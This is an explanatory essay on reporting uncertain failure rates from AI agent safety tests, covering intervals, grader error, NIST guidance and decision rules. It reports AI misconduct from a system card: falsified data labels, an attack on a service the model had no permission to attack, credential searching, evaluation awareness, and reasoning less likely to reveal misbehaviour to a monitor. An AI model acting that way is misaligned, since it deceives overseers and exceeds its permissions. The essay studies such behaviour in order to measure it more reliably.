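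A single interval can hide the larger problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card includes results from Apollo Research, an outside tester. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Wilson intervals are about 0.1% to 0.3% for Astra and 27% to 46% for Sol.

Astra's interval is narrow, but it doesn't account for the model's awareness of being evaluated. Across Apollo's tests, Astra voiced this awareness in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction. Another 10,000 runs would have narrowed the interval but would not have reduced the concern about evaluation awareness.

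In Technical Note 1297, NIST similarly tells laboratories to list every component of their uncertainty and to distinguish those they evaluated with statistics from those they evaluated by other means. NIST also accepts a combined figure. For an agent test, a combined figure will be only as reliable as the distributions chosen for the bias parameters, so it should come after the two separate ranges.

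### How many digits?

One routine flag more or fewer would have moved the rate from 2.4% to 4.6% or 0.2%, so the decimal means nothing and even the 2 is doubtful. Reporting 2.4% would wrongly imply that the testers can distinguish it from 2.3%. Testers should round only the final result, because readers can't reproduce it if the counts or parameters are rounded too.

How to report the rate depends on the width of its range. As a rule of thumb, if the upper end is less than about twice the lower end, a percentage with its range is reasonable. If it is up to about ten times the lower end, the range should come first, since readers tend to remember the first number. Beyond that, the data usually support only an order of magnitude or an upper limit. The invented test is in this last group, because the upper end of its range (15%) is 75 times the lower end (0.2%).

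A count of zero needs an upper limit too. For the deleted backups, "no deletions in 120 runs, so the rate is probably below 2.5%" is more informative than "0.0%", which implies more precision than 120 runs can provide.

### One result reported three ways

For the invented test, reporting that "the agent fails in 2.4% of tasks" would be misleadingly exact. A company with a 5% limit would probably conclude that the agent had passed.

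Reporting that "the agent's failure rate is low" is too vague to be useful. "Low" could mean 0.01% or 10%, so no later evidence could show the claim to be wrong.

An adequate report could read:

> The grader flagged 18 of 120 runs: 14 of 60 in pressure scenarios and 4 of 60 in routine ones. In office work where about 1% of tasks put the agent under pressure, our best estimate is that it leaks data or exceeds its permissions in a few percent of tasks. Sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from below 1% to 15% or more. With the same counts, other plausible assumptions give estimates from below 1% to about 7%. The estimate depends most on how often the grader flags harmless runs. If it flags 2% of them instead of 5%, the estimate rises to about 6%. This test does not show that the rate is below 5%.

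A short table would go with it:

| Correction (invented test) | Value used | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's specificity | 0.95 | Left 76 of 80 labelled harmless runs unflagged |
| Grader's sensitivity | 0.80 | Flagged 16 of 20 labelled failures |
| Test awareness | No correction | Not measured; the range allows for a doubling of the pressure rate |
| Pressure share of real use | 1% | 2 of 200 logged tasks |

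The counts come first because they don't depend on assumptions about the grader or real use. The report splits them by group so that readers can apply other weights. It leaves out "15%" because people would probably quote that figure as the rate in real use, and anyone who wants it can divide 18 by 120.

Putting the estimate in the same sentence as its target makes it harder to quote one without the other. "A few percent" replaces 2.4% because the data aren't precise enough for a decimal. The report uses "15% or more" because the sampling range treats repeated runs of a scenario as independent, which makes it too narrow.

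The table lists test awareness, even though the testers made no correction for it, because readers might otherwise assume it had no effect. The report's last sentence is there because someone with a 5% limit might take "a few percent" as a pass.

### How people read ranges and words

Testers may worry that admitting to so much uncertainty will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments on this question, including one on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Some people saw only a figure, on a subject such as migration or global warming, while others also saw a numerical range or a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain.

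In experiments with public statistics, people noticed when a figure was reported as uncertain, but their trust in the numbers and in the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This supports printing a range instead of a phrase such as "subject to some uncertainty". The ranges tested were much narrower relative to the figures than 0.2% to 15%, though. Readers might react differently to a range that wide, or to one used to decide whether a product is safe to release.

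People also interpret words for probabilities differently from one another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, "very likely" as at least 90% and "very unlikely" as at most 10%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries, using 17 languages, what probabilities they thought such statements conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, but they matched the intended meanings better when the numerical range appeared next to the word.

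Testers who use a verbal scale should therefore print the numbers beside each term every time, not just in a glossary. They also shouldn't use the IPCC's scale to describe failure rates, because it describes how likely a statement is to be true. On that scale, an agent that leaked data in 8% of tasks would count as "very unlikely" to leak.

### What does official guidance ask for?

The most relevant US guidance is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. CAISI released the first public draft on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers language models and agent systems, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results.

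Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that CAISI asks evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid generalising beyond what a benchmark was meant to measure. CAISI also encourages them to consider publishing results for individual test items and to release transcripts. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's warning that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which can cause "random or systematic variations", a distinction close to that between sampling error and bias.

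The comment period ended on 31 March 2026, and the document still appears to be a draft. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, the renamed center asked for comments on a separate draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That draft is about uplift, which is how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

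The Princeton researchers mainly criticize AI 800-2 for concentrating on accuracy. In their study of 14 models, with five runs of each task, accuracy rose steadily from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They want evaluators to report how much each task's results vary between runs, the worst outcomes, and how severe the failures were. Severity matters for the invented agent too, since the same failure rate could come from misdirected calendar entries or leaked salaries.

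In the *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and 17 other groups asked for separate results by race, sex and other protected characteristics in high-stakes uses, and for advice on what to do when an evaluation finds harm. In NFHA's own test of housing recommendations, people who checked the raw data found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. The Box Commons, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asked NIST to acknowledge non-technical readers because certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluation results.

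International guidance leaves a larger gap for agent safety tests. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU, published *Best Practice*, which builds on the NIST draft and advises outside evaluators to check automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. But it excludes three things involved in reporting an agent's failure rate: the interpretation of results, agent evaluations, and "propensity" evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

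### What do 2026 safety reports contain?

The GPT-6 Astra system card uses different reporting standards for different tests. OpenAI gives full counts for the replay of internal coding tasks, with 34 high-severity flags for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives 95% confidence intervals for one set of jailbreak tests.

The table for a test of office and web tasks gives percentages to one decimal place but not the number of runs. Astra had a misaligned outcome 3.4% of the time, or 3.0% when OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for approval. Its rate of service disruption was 0.0% without the policy and 0.3% with it. Without the counts, readers can't tell whether the policy made disruption more common or the difference is chance, and they can't calculate an upper limit for the 0.0%.

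OpenAI revised the card on 9 September 2026, six days after publishing it, to explain what a result of zero means. It added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider such results alongside the remaining failures, the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

One such zero comes from a set of hacking exercises in which OpenAI planted a shortcut to the answer in a service that the model had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted service in 55.4% of cases, while Astra never did. OpenAI notes that the test provides limited evidence about other tasks because it covers only two planted services in unusually difficult exercises.

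The revision is an improvement, because readers can easily mistake a row of zeros for proof of safety, but it only adds a caveat in words. An upper limit beside each zero would also have shown which failure rates the test could rule out on its own scenarios.

The Singapore-Korea evaluation comes closer to the format described here. The institutes published the number of runs, the share of criteria that didn't apply, how often people agreed with the grader, and separate results from the two test systems, but they did not reweight the results to reflect real use. METR published GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon under three treatments of cheating, which showed how much the result depended on that choice.

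PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, a government agency, cautioned in advance against overinterpreting the first results of its new testing programme because the programme would begin with relatively few datasets and tasks.

### Using a rough rate in a decision

When a failure would do much more harm than a delay, the company should compare the upper end of the range, including both sampling error and uncertain bias, with its safety limit. The test supports release if the whole range is below the limit, and the agent fails if the whole range is above it. If the limit lies inside the range, as 5% does for the invented agent, the test is inconclusive, and the company could test more, add safeguards or allow only low-risk uses.

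The company can also work out how much more testing would settle the question. Suppose the testers wrote new routine tasks, ran each one once and had people read every record. If the pressure rate stays at 24.4% and pressure situations make up 1% of use, a little over 60 tasks without a failure would bring the upper limit for the overall rate down to 5%. But if the true routine rate were 2%, the agent would have only about a 29% chance of completing that many without a failure, so the testers should plan for a larger sample.

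A ranking of two agents can be reliable even when neither rate is accurate. If the grader makes the same errors on both agents, and one has a lower failure rate in every group of scenarios, that agent will have the lower overall rate whatever weights the testers use. Total flags alone are not enough to rank the agents. Suppose a second agent had 6 flags in the 60 pressure runs and 6 in the 60 routine runs. Its total of 12 is lower than the first agent's 18, but with pressure at 1% of use, its corrected rate is higher, at 6.7% compared with 2.4%. That reversal depends on the second agent's two extra routine flags, so the testers shouldn't be confident in either order.

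OpenAI's comparison of 34 flags with 73 is stronger. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for Astra's reduction is about 30% to 69%. Astra voiced awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which could have lowered Astra's flag count. But when OpenAI kept only tasks where neither model voiced awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer high-severity flags.

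The monitor is a more serious concern because it judged misbehaviour by reading each model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information there. Assuming negligible false alarms, Astra's true rate would be higher than Sol's if the monitor's sensitivity for Astra were less than about 47% of its sensitivity for Sol. That would be a large difference, but only human labels for both models could rule it out. The ranking also doesn't hold for every kind of misbehaviour, since Astra received more flags for searching for credentials.

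Testers should sometimes withhold the corrected rate, either because the grader flags harmless runs almost as often as failures or because the result depends mainly on an unmeasured parameter whose plausible values would lead to opposite decisions. They should still publish the counts and explain why they did not correct them. Apollo's results in the Astra card are a good example, because the card reports 17 in 10,000 along with Apollo's reasons for not relying on it.

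### Do wide ranges invite inaction?

When a report gives a range from below 1% to 15%, a developer can quote the low end, a critic can quote the high end, and an official who would prefer not to act can say that the science is unsettled. A single number at least makes them discuss whether that rate is acceptable.

But reporting only 2.4% wouldn't remove the disagreement, because the critic could still recalculate the rate with a specificity of 0.98 and make the testers look careless or dishonest. Agreeing on the decision rule before the test is a better protection. If the company has already said that it will release the agent only if the upper end of the range is below 5%, quoting the low end doesn't help anyone who wants to release it. The rule also makes inaction harder, because after an unclear result the agent stays unreleased, or in restricted use, until someone gathers better evidence.

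This reply works less well when nobody has the power to enforce a rule, or when the agent is already in use, so doing nothing leaves it in use. Then the testers can at least say which measurement would narrow the range with the least effort. For the invented agent, that is having people read the 60 routine runs.
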